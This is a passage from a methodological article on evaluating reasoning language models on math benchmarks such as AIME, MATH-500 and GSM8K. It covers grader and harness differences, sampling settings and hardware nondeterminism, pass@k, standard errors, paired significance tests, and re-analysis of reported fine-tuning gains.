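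The two may agree because both accepted the same mistake, so the MathArena team built a viewer that flags outputs for a person to check. It flags suspiciously short responses, which may mean the company hosting the model has imposed its own token limit. It also flags answers the program could not parse, and responses in which the right answer appears in the reasoning but the program did not extract it.

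Loosening the grader can also distort the score. To find out why Phi-4-Reasoning had failed, Manik and Wang applied a parser that searched the whole response for a likely answer, and the model's GSM8K score rose from at most 4.2% to between 44.5% and 50.8%. Neither figure is a good estimate of the model's ability, because strict grading counts unfinished work as wrong, while lenient grading can give credit for a number that the model wrote down partway through and might later have rejected. Manik and Wang rightly used the lenient score only as a diagnosis. A run with a higher length limit would have given a proper score.

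### Two harnesses, one model

Harnesses differ in their prompts, their software for running the model and their rules for extracting answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two widely used harnesses, lighteval and evalchemy, keeping the model, hardware, sampling settings and seeds the same. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% on both, while s1.1-7B scored 22.2% on lighteval and 17.7% on evalchemy. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that such differences are usually 1 or 2 points but can change the order of closely matched models.

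This experiment is too small to settle the matter. Three seeds on 30 problems make 90 attempts, so s1.1-7B's two scores correspond to 20 and 16 correct answers. At a success rate of about 20%, the standard error on 90 attempts is about 4 percentage points. Even with the same seed, a slight change in the prompt makes the model write different answers. The gap of four answers could therefore easily be chance, and so could the perfect agreement on the other model.

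A sharper test is to save the outputs from one harness and grade them with both harnesses' graders. Because the outputs are identical, any difference in score must come from the graders. To isolate the effect of the prompt, the evaluator can grade the outputs from both harnesses with the same program.

Differences between published scores can be much larger. For example, published MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B include 49.4% (Shao et al.), 64.3% (Hochlehnert et al.) and 72.2% (Wu et al.). Anyone who fine-tunes this model and gets 70% can report a gain of 21 points, a gain of 6 or a loss of 2, depending on which published baseline they use. A valid comparison requires rerunning the baseline on the same harness as the new model.

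### A change of format that looks like better reasoning

Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a small model on a thousand worked solutions, all of which end with a boxed answer. The developer then runs the original and the fine-tuned model on MATH-500, once per problem, with a limit of 2,048 tokens and a grader that accepts only boxed answers. The score rises from 48.0% to 60.6%, which looks like a large gain in mathematical ability. These invented counts show where it came from:

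| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated answers | 30 | 10 |
| Finished answers without a box | 90 | 5 |
| Boxed answers | 380 | 485 |
| Correct boxed answers | 240 | 303 |
| **Score from boxed answers** | **48.0%** | **60.6%** |
| Correct answers without a box | 60 | 2 |
| **Score after regrading** | **60.0%** | **61.0%** |

Before fine-tuning, the model often ended with a sentence such as "The probability is therefore 1/5", which the grader marked wrong because the answer was not in a box. Fine-tuning taught the model to box its answers. With a second grader that also accepts answers in plain sentences, the gain from fine-tuning is 1 point instead of 12.6.

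**The share of outputs with no readable answer** is the quickest warning sign. Its drop from 24% to 3% here, counting truncated answers, is large enough to account for the whole gain. But a low share doesn't rule out extraction errors. On MATH, Manik and Wang's harness extracted something from every Phi-4-Reasoning response, yet the model scored less than 4% because most of the extracted text was not its answer.

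The length limit truncated 6% of outputs before and 2% after, so by the bounds above, the true gain after regrading lies between −5 and +3 points. The remaining 1-point gain could therefore come from shorter solutions, and the developer should rerun the 40 truncated attempts with a higher limit.

**Regrading by a second method** requires the full text of every output, so the harness must save it. The second grader can be a different program or a language model that has the reference answer. Another option is to add "Final answer:" to the end of the saved output and let the model write only the answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee tried this on their chain-of-thought results for ARC-Challenge, restricting the model to the four option letters. It raised the average of five small models from 14.2% to 80.8%, slightly above the 79.6% they averaged with the other prompts. Searching for phrases such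 as "the correct answer is" reached 75.5%, and did worst on Qwen2.5-7B because of that model's repeated letters. On mathematics, adding "Final answer:" gives truncated outputs an unearned chance to be marked correct, so it works best on outputs that finished normally.

Regrading keeps all 500 problems in both conditions. Accuracy computed only on the boxed answers may compare problems of different difficulty, because the model may box its answers more often on easy problems. In the example, this method still correctly suggests that little has changed, with 63.2% before and 62.5% after.

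Someone should also read a sample of the outputs that both graders marked wrong, since two programs can make the same mistake. If none of 30 randomly chosen outputs is correct, the true share of wrongly rejected answers is probably below 10%. That is reassuring if fine-tuning seems to have added 30 points, but if it seems to have added 3, someone should read several hundred outputs, or at least those for every problem that was graded differently before and after fine-tuning.

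## Sampling settings, random seeds and hardware

Even with the prompt, length limit and grader fixed, the same model can get different scores on the same questions. Most of the difference comes from random sampling of words, and the rest from rounding in the arithmetic, which depends on the machine and on how many questions it processes at once.

For each next word, the model gives every candidate a number z, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

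pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose three candidates for the next token have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.6, these become 73%, 23% and 4%. A top-p of 0.95 then removes the third candidate, because the first two already hold 96%, and the software picks between those two with probabilities of 76% and 24%. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens contains many such choices, and a different word early on can lead to a different solution.

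A fixed seed repeats the random draws for one model, but it does not pair the outputs of two models. Once their probabilities differ, the same seed leads to unrelated texts, so runs with seed 7 before and after fine-tuning are two separate samples.

### Variation between seeds

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models with 20 seeds each on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems from the AIME's qualifying contest. Six of the models had 1.5 billion parameters (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and five models trained further from it) and three had 7 billion. Scores varied between seeds by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023.

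Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the swings as standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but 15 is too high. If the attempts at 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation of a single run's score is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. Their own main results, from ten seeds with settings tuned for each model, show at most about 9 points on any test and mostly 3 to 6 on AIME 2024. The 15 points are probably the distance between the best and worst of the 20 runs, which would be typical for a standard deviation of 4. Here are some of those main results (average score and standard deviation between runs, with three seeds for MATH-500):

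| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 71.5 ± 3.9 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| OpenRS2-1.5B | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 73.0 ± 5.7 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 76.2 ± 4.6 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 71.4 ± 3.9 | 88.3 ± 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 52.3 ± 6.3 | 91.5 ± 2.7 | 94.1 ± 0.3 |

MATH-500 scores vary much less between runs than AIME scores because MATH-500 has more questions and these models almost always solve the easy ones. On AIME, comparing a lucky run of OpenRS2 (39.0%) with an unlucky run of its parent (23.9%) would suggest a 15-point gain, although their averages differ by less than 3 points.

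The OpenRS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues could not reproduce them. Lucky seeds are an unlikely cause, since the developers based their AIME scores on 32 attempts per problem. A difference in the evaluation harness or the baseline seems more plausible.

Averaging K runs divides the standard deviation of the score by √K. Suppose two models' true averages on the same 30 problems are 5 points apart, and each model's score has a standard deviation of 5 points across runs. The weaker model scores higher about 24% of the time with one run each, and about 1% of the time when each model's score is averaged over ten runs.

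### Temperature and top-p

Hochlehnert and colleagues also varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p fixed at 0.9. This moved a model's average score by up to 15 points. Varying top-p in the same way, at a temperature of 0.8, moved it by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but more variation between runs, while higher top-p generally improved scores without making them less stable.

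Some of this movement is due to chance. If a model's runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, its ten-run averages have a standard deviation of 1.6, and the best and worst of 11 equally good settings will typically be about 5 points apart. Across nine models and two small contests, the largest such gap would be about 7 points, so the 8-point effect of top-p may be mostly noise. The effect of temperature is probably real, at least in part, because higher temperatures helped on all three tests. The score at temperature 0 is the least certain in the sweep, because all ten seeds give nearly the same answers there and averaging them removes little noise.

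The best setting differs between models, so a shared temperature can favour one condition over the other. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across tests. As with prompts, the tuning should use problems that are not in the test, because the best of 11 equally good settings would score about 2.5 points too high in this example.

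### Always taking the likeliest word

Many evaluators avoid the problem by setting the temperature to 0, a method called greedy decoding. It takes little compute because it gives one answer per question, and it looks stable, but it measures something different from pass@1. Averaged sampled runs estimate how often the model solves a question at the chosen settings. A greedy run checks whether one chain of thought, built from the most likely word at each step, ends in the right answer. If a model solves a problem in 60% of samples, its greedy score on that problem is still either 0 or 1.

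Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, measured how much this matters. They gave 20 reasoning models 80 sampled attempts and one greedy attempt at every problem in four contests of 30 problems each. They then compared the ranking from all 80 attempts with rankings from a single attempt, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The values for one sampled run are averages over the 80 attempts, and three of them follow from differences that Hariri and colleagues report:

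| Contest | One greedy run | One sampled run |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

A τ of 0.64 means that about 18% of model pairs are in the wrong order, and 0.79 means about 10%. The greedy run did worse on all four contests, by the widest margin on HMMT, the hardest. Hariri and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding explores too little on hard problems, while sampling sometimes finds another route to the solution.

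Adding the greedy result to a single sampled run made rankings more stable on every contest but less accurate on HMMT. Pooling the four contests worked better, raising τ for one sampled run to 0.87.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

Even with no random draws, a model often gives different answers to the same question. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 from left to right, since 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Language models often run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three decimal digits.

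In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the changing order of addition to parallel threads in the graphics card. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* quotes this explanation and argues that it is incomplete. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one card gives identical results. The differences come from the batch, the group of requests that the card processes together. The software chooses its order of addition partly by batch size, so a request can get slightly different numbers when it runs alone than when it runs with others. On a shared server, the batch depends on other users' requests.

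Outputs can vary between runs even on a private machine, because the batch changes whenever one answer finishes before the others. *Vosti* (2026) lists other causes in the serving software, such as splitting long prompts into chunks, reusing stored results for text the model has already read, and drafting several words at once.

Rounding matters only when two words are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one machine setup. On another setup, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

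Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, combining two types of graphics card, two or four cards, and three batch sizes. They compared BF16 with FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven decimal digits. These are the standard deviations of the scores across the 12 setups (in points):

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
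| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The two reasoning models vary most on AIME, probably because their long answers contain more near-ties. In BF16, more than 90% of the first model's MATH-500 answers diverged between setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its 9.2-point variation on AIME is about as large as independent random attempts could produce. A greedy BF16 run of a reasoning model is therefore close to a single random draw, and changing the seed does not provide more draws to average.

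### How much does the hardware matter?

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five compute clusters with different graphics cards and memory. On AIME 2024, the average score varied between clusters by up to 8 points for an OpenRS model and 6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B.

Sampling noise alone could produce most of this variation. The 7-billion-parameter model's runs have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so averages of ten runs have a standard deviation of 2.0. The highest and lowest of five such averages would typically be 4.6 points apart, so a gap of 6 is unremarkable. For the OpenRS models, the expected gap is between 3.4 and 5.7 points, depending on the version. A gap of 8 is on the high side, but it is the largest that Hochlehnert and colleagues highlight, and the largest of several gaps is usually bigger than a typical one.

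Even if every cluster used the same seeds, tiny rounding differences would lead a model to generate different words, so each run would be a fresh attempt. Moving to a new cluster would then be like changing the seed, and would not make the model better or worse.

Yuan and colleagues' sampled runs support this view. Yuan and colleagues measured how much pass@1 on AIME 2024 varied across six setups, first with 16 attempts per problem and then with 64. If the variation is sampling noise, four times as many attempts should halve the standard deviation. It fell from 1.7 to 0.4 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B in BF16, and by between 30% and 75% for the other three models. At 64 attempts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B varied more in FP32 (0.7 points) than in BF16, which points to sampling noise rather than limited precision, the cause to which Yuan and colleagues attribute most of the variation.

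A cluster could still have a systematic effect, for example through an outdated software version or an incorrectly loaded model. An evaluator can check for this by repeating the ten runs on one cluster with new seeds. If the two averages from that cluster differ as much as the averages from two clusters, there is no sign of a hardware effect.

### Making runs repeatable

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random draws but not the rounding. Repeating a run exactly at a temperature above 0 requires a fixed seed and arithmetic that does not depend on the batch.

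Running everything in FP32 comes close to giving the same output on different setups, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged between setups.

Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs. SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the method and lets users set a seed for each request. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang and 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's own version. vLLM,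 another such program, also uses the method, but *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for repeatable output could slow down every other request in the batch.

Newer methods are faster. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape, which is enough for most standard calculations because they give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, provided the batch's shape stays the same. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few batch-dependent values that the software uses to choose its calculations. On models of 30 and 70 billion parameters, each word took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in the existing deterministic modes.

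Repeatable runs help an evaluator find bugs and let others confirm a score exactly, but they do not make the score a better estimate of the model's ability. For example, a greedy run on AIME is still one attempt at each of 30 problems, even if it can be repeated exactly.

### Instability beyond small models

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability in larger models, mostly commercial ones. The study repeated every configuration 30 times on six tasks, none among the four benchmarks here. On a test of questions that require combining several facts, the best prompting strategy beat a close competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs. Scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7. The companies' servers may cause part of the variation at temperature 0, but some of the strategies also involve random choices of their own.

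Potatmitis and colleagues also found that differences between whole runs accounted for about 1% of the variation in individual results. This suggests that luck on one question has little to do with luck on the next, as assumed in the calculations above.

### Pass@1, pass@k and majority voting

Several attempts at each question can produce two scores besides pass@1. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a question the model solves with probability p. Majority voting marks only the most common of the k answers. A developer who averages accuracy over 64 attempts is reporting pass@1, not pass@64, so the names are easy to confuse.

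The choice can change which model looks better. Suppose model A always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, while model B solves every question 40% of the time (scores in %):

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50 | 40 |
| Pass@5 | 50 | 92 |
| Vote of five, wrong answers all the same | 50 | 32 |
| Vote of five, wrong answers all different | 50 | 71 |

Model A scores higher than model B on pass@1 but much lower on pass@5. The result of voting depends on whether model B repeats the same mistake. If it does, the wrong answer wins the vote, but if its wrong answers are scattered, two correct answers are enough to win.

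Similar reversals occur in real comparisons. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' AIME 2024 results, II-Thought-1.5B led its parent, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, by 2.5 points on pass@1 but trailed it by 3.5 on pass@5 and 3.6 on pass@10. DeepScaleR's lead over the same parent shrank from 9.0 points on pass@1 to 0.2 on pass@10. The further training seems to have made DeepScaleR more reliable on problems its parent could already solve occasionally, without helping it solve many new ones. By contrast, s1.1-7B's lead over Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grew from 5.7 to 13.5 points.

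These gaps are uncertain because 3.6 points is about one problem in 30. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the theory that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied and so lowers pass@k, and found no consistent pattern of this kind across three contests.

In *MixReasoning*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-8B switch between detailed and brief reasoning within an answer. On AIME 2024, the method's lead over the original model grew from 2.7 points on pass@1 to 6.7 on pass@5. On MATH-500, it led by 0.5 points on pass@1 and trailed by 0.1 points, or less than one question, on pass@5.

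Pass@1 is the best default for comparing conditions, since it measures what a user gets from a single answer. Pass@k makes sense when something can check each attempt, as tests can for code. On AIME, only someone who already knows the answer can pick out the correct attempt, and scattered guessing also raises pass@k. A model that narrows a problem to ten candidates and guesses gets 10% on pass@1 but 65% on pass@10.

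Majority voting needs no answer key, so people can use it in practice, but it is a noisy way to compare models. On a question that a model solves 40% of the time, the score from a majority vote over five attempts has about twice the standard deviation of the average score of those attempts. In Potatmitis and colleagues' tests, voting over several chains of thought varied more from run to run than any of the nine other strategies, and scored lower on average than a single chain of thought.

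### Choosing the settings

Both conditions should use the same software version, type and number of graphics cards, number format and maximum batch size. This rules out systematic differences with little extra work, though it doesn't guarantee identical outputs. The evaluator should also report the temperature, top-p and any top-k, which limits the choice to the k most likely words (Lu and colleagues used k = 20).

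Temperature and top-p are worth tuning for each condition. If that takes too much compute, the developer's recommended settings are a reasonable substitute. For reasoning models, these are often a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. A fine-tuned model may need different values from its parent, so running both models at one shared setting as well shows whether the result depends on how the sampling settings were tuned.

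For small tests such as AIME, Hochlehnert and colleagues propose doing at least ten runs and reporting the average and standard deviation. Ten is a sensible minimum. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 1.6, which is enough to detect a 5-point difference on the same questions but not a 2-point one. About 60 runs would reduce it to 0.6. For MATH-500, three runs are usually enough.

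Ten runs on AIME take about as many tokens as one run on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B averaged about 12,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2024 in Lu and colleagues' tests, so ten runs through its 30 questions take about 3.6 million tokens. One run through GSM8K's 1,319 questions, at 2,400 tokens each, takes 3.2 million. A harness that reuses one seed for all ten runs may produce ten copies of the same answers, so it is worth checking that the saved outputs differ before averaging the scores.

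## Deciding whether two conditions differ

Averaging ten runs makes a score steadier, but the evaluator still has to judge whether the gap between two averages is larger than chance alone would produce. Some of the chance variation comes from the model's answers, which differ from run to run. The rest comes from the choice of questions, because another 30 problems of the same kind would have given a different score.

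### The standard error of one score

The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For one run through n questions with a share p correct, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a 50% score on AIME is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. It is 1.6 points for 85% on MATH-500, 0.6 for 95% on GSM8K and 0.4 for 75% on MMLU. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so an AIME score of 50% is compatible with a true success rate from 32% to 68%.

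The interval assumes that the average of many results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that tests with fewer than a few hundred questions are too small for this, and that the error bars usually come out too narrow. The formula fails when a model answers every question correctly or none, because the standard error is then zero. According to *TCSAlgBench* (2026), MathArena's September 2026 results gave both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 100% on AIME 2026. The Wilson interval, a better choice for small tests, runs from 89% to 100% for 30 correct answers out of 30. For a model that solves none, as Praxis did with thinking off, it runs from 0% to 11%.

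### Noise from answers and noise from questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty into two parts. Let x be the model's chance of solving a given question, and K the number of attempts at each question. Then

SE² = (Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/K) / n

Var(x) measures how much the chance of success varies from question to question, and E[x(1 − x)] is the average randomness in answers to the same question. More attempts per question reduce only the second term's contribution to the error, while more questions reduce both.

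If the questions' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between attempts at the same question is 1/6. On 30 questions, the standard error is then 9.1 percentage points with one attempt per question, 5.8 with ten and 5.4 with 64, and more attempts cannot reduce it below 5.3.

The standard deviation between runs, which many developers report, measures only the random variation in a model's answers. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' ten runs, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The standard error of that average is about 1.5 points for those 30 problems. A single run at that score has a total standard error of 8.3 points, and subtracting the variance between runs leaves a standard error of 6.7 points from the choice of questions. As an estimate of the model's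 ability on AIME problems in general, the ten-run average has a standard error of about 6.9 points.

For the same reason, the correct way to calculate the standard error from 300 attempts at 30 questions is to average the attempts at each question first, then use the 30 averages. Treating the attempts as 300 separate questions, by putting n = 300 into the first formula, gives a standard error of 2.9 points at a score of 50%, half the 5.8 above.

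Greedy decoding does not solve the problem either, because it turns the chance of success on each question into 0 or 1. In Miller's example of true/false questions, with chances again spread evenly between 0 and 1, this removes the noise from answers but triples Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4, which repeated runs cannot reduce. For MMLU with letter probabilities, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability of the correct letter, which removes the noise from answers without increasing Var(x).

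### Comparing question by question

If two conditions use different questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Most comparisons use the same questions for both conditions, and some of the noise cancels because a hard problem is usually hard for both. The evaluator can account for this by subtracting the first condition's result from the second's on each question. The standard error of the average difference is then √(Var(d)/n), where d is the difference on one question and n is the number of questions.

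Suppose a model attempts 30 problems once each and gets 12 right (40%) before fine-tuning and 18 right (60%) afterwards. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 20-point gap has a standard error of 12.6 points, so it is 1.6 standard errors and not significant. But if the 18 include all of the original 12, the per-problem difference d is 1 on six problems and 0 on the other 24. The standard error drops to 7.4 points, and the gap is 2.7 standard errors.

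**McNemar's test** uses only the questions on which the two results differ. If fine-tuning had done nothing, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability that six tosses all land on the same side is 2/64, or 3.1%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. A bell-curve approximation would have given 0.7%, a small example of the overconfidence that Bowyer and colleagues warn about.

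**The permutation test** repeatedly flips the signs of the d values at random and counts how often their total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. In the example, two of the 64 possible sign patterns qualify, so the p-value is again 3.1%. The test also works when d is the difference between two averages over several attempts, provided it flips one sign per question, not one per attempt.

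If the model had instead gained nine problems and lost three, the scores would still be 40% and 60%, but the probability would be 15%. The evaluator therefore needs the result on each question, because the two scores alone are not enough to decide whether the conditions differ.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured how much pairing helps across more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two models is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Pairing therefore makes the standard error of the difference about 1.4 times smaller than treating the scores as independent. This doesn't hold on MMLU for models that score close to chance, because their guesses are unrelated and pairing reduces the error less.

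Pairing helps more when each model also answers each question repeatedly. On MATH-500, with about 1,000 answers per question from each model, Wang found that the questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error of a difference as the answers did. On HumanEval, which has only 164 questions, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant with neither technique, by 8 with either one alone, and by 2 to 4 with both.

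### The smallest detectable difference

Before running a comparison, the evaluator can work out how large a gap the test is likely to reveal. The usual standard is a true difference that a test at the 5% threshold would find 80% of the time. This is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference (in points):

| Benchmark and score | Standard error, one run | Detectable, one run each | Detectable, ten runs each |
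|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year, 50% | 9.1 | 26 | 14 |
| MATH-500, 85% | 1.6 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K, 95% | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, 75% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The one-run figures use Wang's rule. The ten-run figures assume that the questions contribute half as much noise as the answers, which is Wang's upper value for MATH-500 and only a guess for the others. Two conditions of one model may respond so similarly to each question that the noise from questions nearly vanishes. Ten runs on AIME could then detect a difference of about 8 points. Using three years of AIME instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 26 points to 15 with one run, and from 14 to 8 with ten runs.

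Miller gives a comparable example with 198 questions, where going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. These figures are slightly off because Miller uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models' chances of success, while Miller's assumptions imply 1/12. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8, so the extra attempts still lower the detectable difference by a similar amount.

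If the evaluator knows the share D of questions on which two conditions disagree, the detectable difference on n questions is about 2.8 × √(D/n). *PolyRoute* (2026) uses 3.42 instead of 2.8 because it sets a stricter significance threshold of 1%. If a compressed copy of a model changes the result on only 4% of MATH-500 questions, one run can detect a difference of 2.5 points. Compression often changes few results, so it can be easier to test than fine-tuning.

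*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that effects smaller than the detectable difference can still turn out significant, but a test misses them more often than it finds them. A bigger danger is that significant results exaggerate the true effect. If the true gain on AIME is 5 points and each condition gets one run, a gain has to reach about 18 points to be significant, so any significant gain will be more than three times the true one.

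### Re-measuring the gains from reinforcement learning

Hochlehnert and colleagues applied one harness to models whose developers had reported gains from further training. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and five models that other groups made from it by reinforcement learning (average and standard deviation between runs, in %, with ten runs for AIME and three for MATH-500):

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
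|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| OpenRS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

OpenRS2 gained 2.6 points on AIME 2024, with a standard error of 2.9 from variation between runs alone, and 0.4 points on AIME 2025, so there is no sign of an improvement. DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025, each more than three standard errors by the same measure. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that it is the only one of the models with robust gains across benchmarks.

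Noise from the questions makes even DeepScaleR's gain less certain on a single exam. If the questions contribute half as much noise as the answers, the gain is about 1.7 standard errors on AIME 2024 and 2.0 on AIME 2025. It is about 2.6 on the two exams combined, which is good evidence that the scores differ. Adding a second exam helps far more here than running the first one ten more times.

Whether the other models improved is less clear than Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest. They support their general conclusion with a chart in which the gains on AIME 2024 fall inside the range of scores from single runs of the original model. That test is too strict for ten-run averages, which vary much less than single runs. STILL-3 gained 6.0 points on AIME 2024, which is 2.6 standard errors counting only run-to-run noise, but only 1.7 points on AIME 2025. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and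 4.7 on AIME 2025, and the second gain is 2.3 standard errors. FastCuRL probably did improve, but by less than its AIME 2024 gain suggests.

Reinforcement learning on base models gave a different pattern. The table shows gains over the starting model, with supervised fine-tuning in the last two rows for comparison (in points):

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
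| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 | −0.9 | 12.2 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 | 0.1 | 15.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 | 15.7 | 19.3 |
| s1.1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7 | 13.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 18.7 | 11.2 |

LIMR and Oat-Zero made clear gains on AIME 2024 and none on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting, which fits the other signs that AIME 2024 is contaminated. The low starting score of 8.7% on AIME 2025 explains only part of the difference. LIMR's odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.7 on AIME 2024, and the same factor would have added about 5 points on AIME 2025.

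The gains on MATH-500 are far too large to be chance, but they could come mostly from format and recall, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points there when trained with random rewards. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of that model scored 82.9% on MATH-500, above LIMR (76.5%) and Oat-Zero (79.4%). Among these models, only Open Reasoner Zero also beat the instruction-tuned version of its starting model, by about 7 or 8 points on all three tests.

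OpenThinker's gains support Hochlehnert and colleagues' view that supervised fine-tuning generalises better, but the comparison is uneven. OpenThinker and s1.1 started from a model that did not write long chains of thought and learned from a much stronger reasoning model's solutions. DeepScaleR and its siblings started from a model that had already been trained this way, so they had less to gain.

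### One trained model or a training method

All these tests check whether two particular sets of weights differ. A claim about a training method also has to allow for variation between training runs, which Kocyigit and Yildirim's intervals did not include.

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, trained 30-billion-parameter models to combine the strengths of several specialised ones and tested them with 50 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. They warn that their standard errors cover only the evaluation, not variation between training runs. When they repeated one experiment with three training seeds, the combined model kept 81%, 84% and 95% of the specialists' gains, averaged over accuracy, quality of reasoning and brevity. Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed and, on one question-answering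 test, found significant differences more often than expected by chance.

Three training runs per method are often practical for a small model. If they are not, the evaluator can still claim that this fine-tuned model beats its parent, but has little evidence that a model from another run of the same method would too.

### Can 30 questions rank models?

MathArena seems to contradict the advice to distrust small contests. Balunovic and colleagues argue that a contest with 30 or 40 problems reliably separates most models, and note that people use contests of this size to rank human competitors. They use paired permutation tests to count how many models are significantly better or worse than a given model, which gives a range for its rank. On AIME 2025, with 51 models and four attempts per problem, the range was 1st to 9th for GPT-5, 36th to 43rd for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, and 47th to 49th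 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B.

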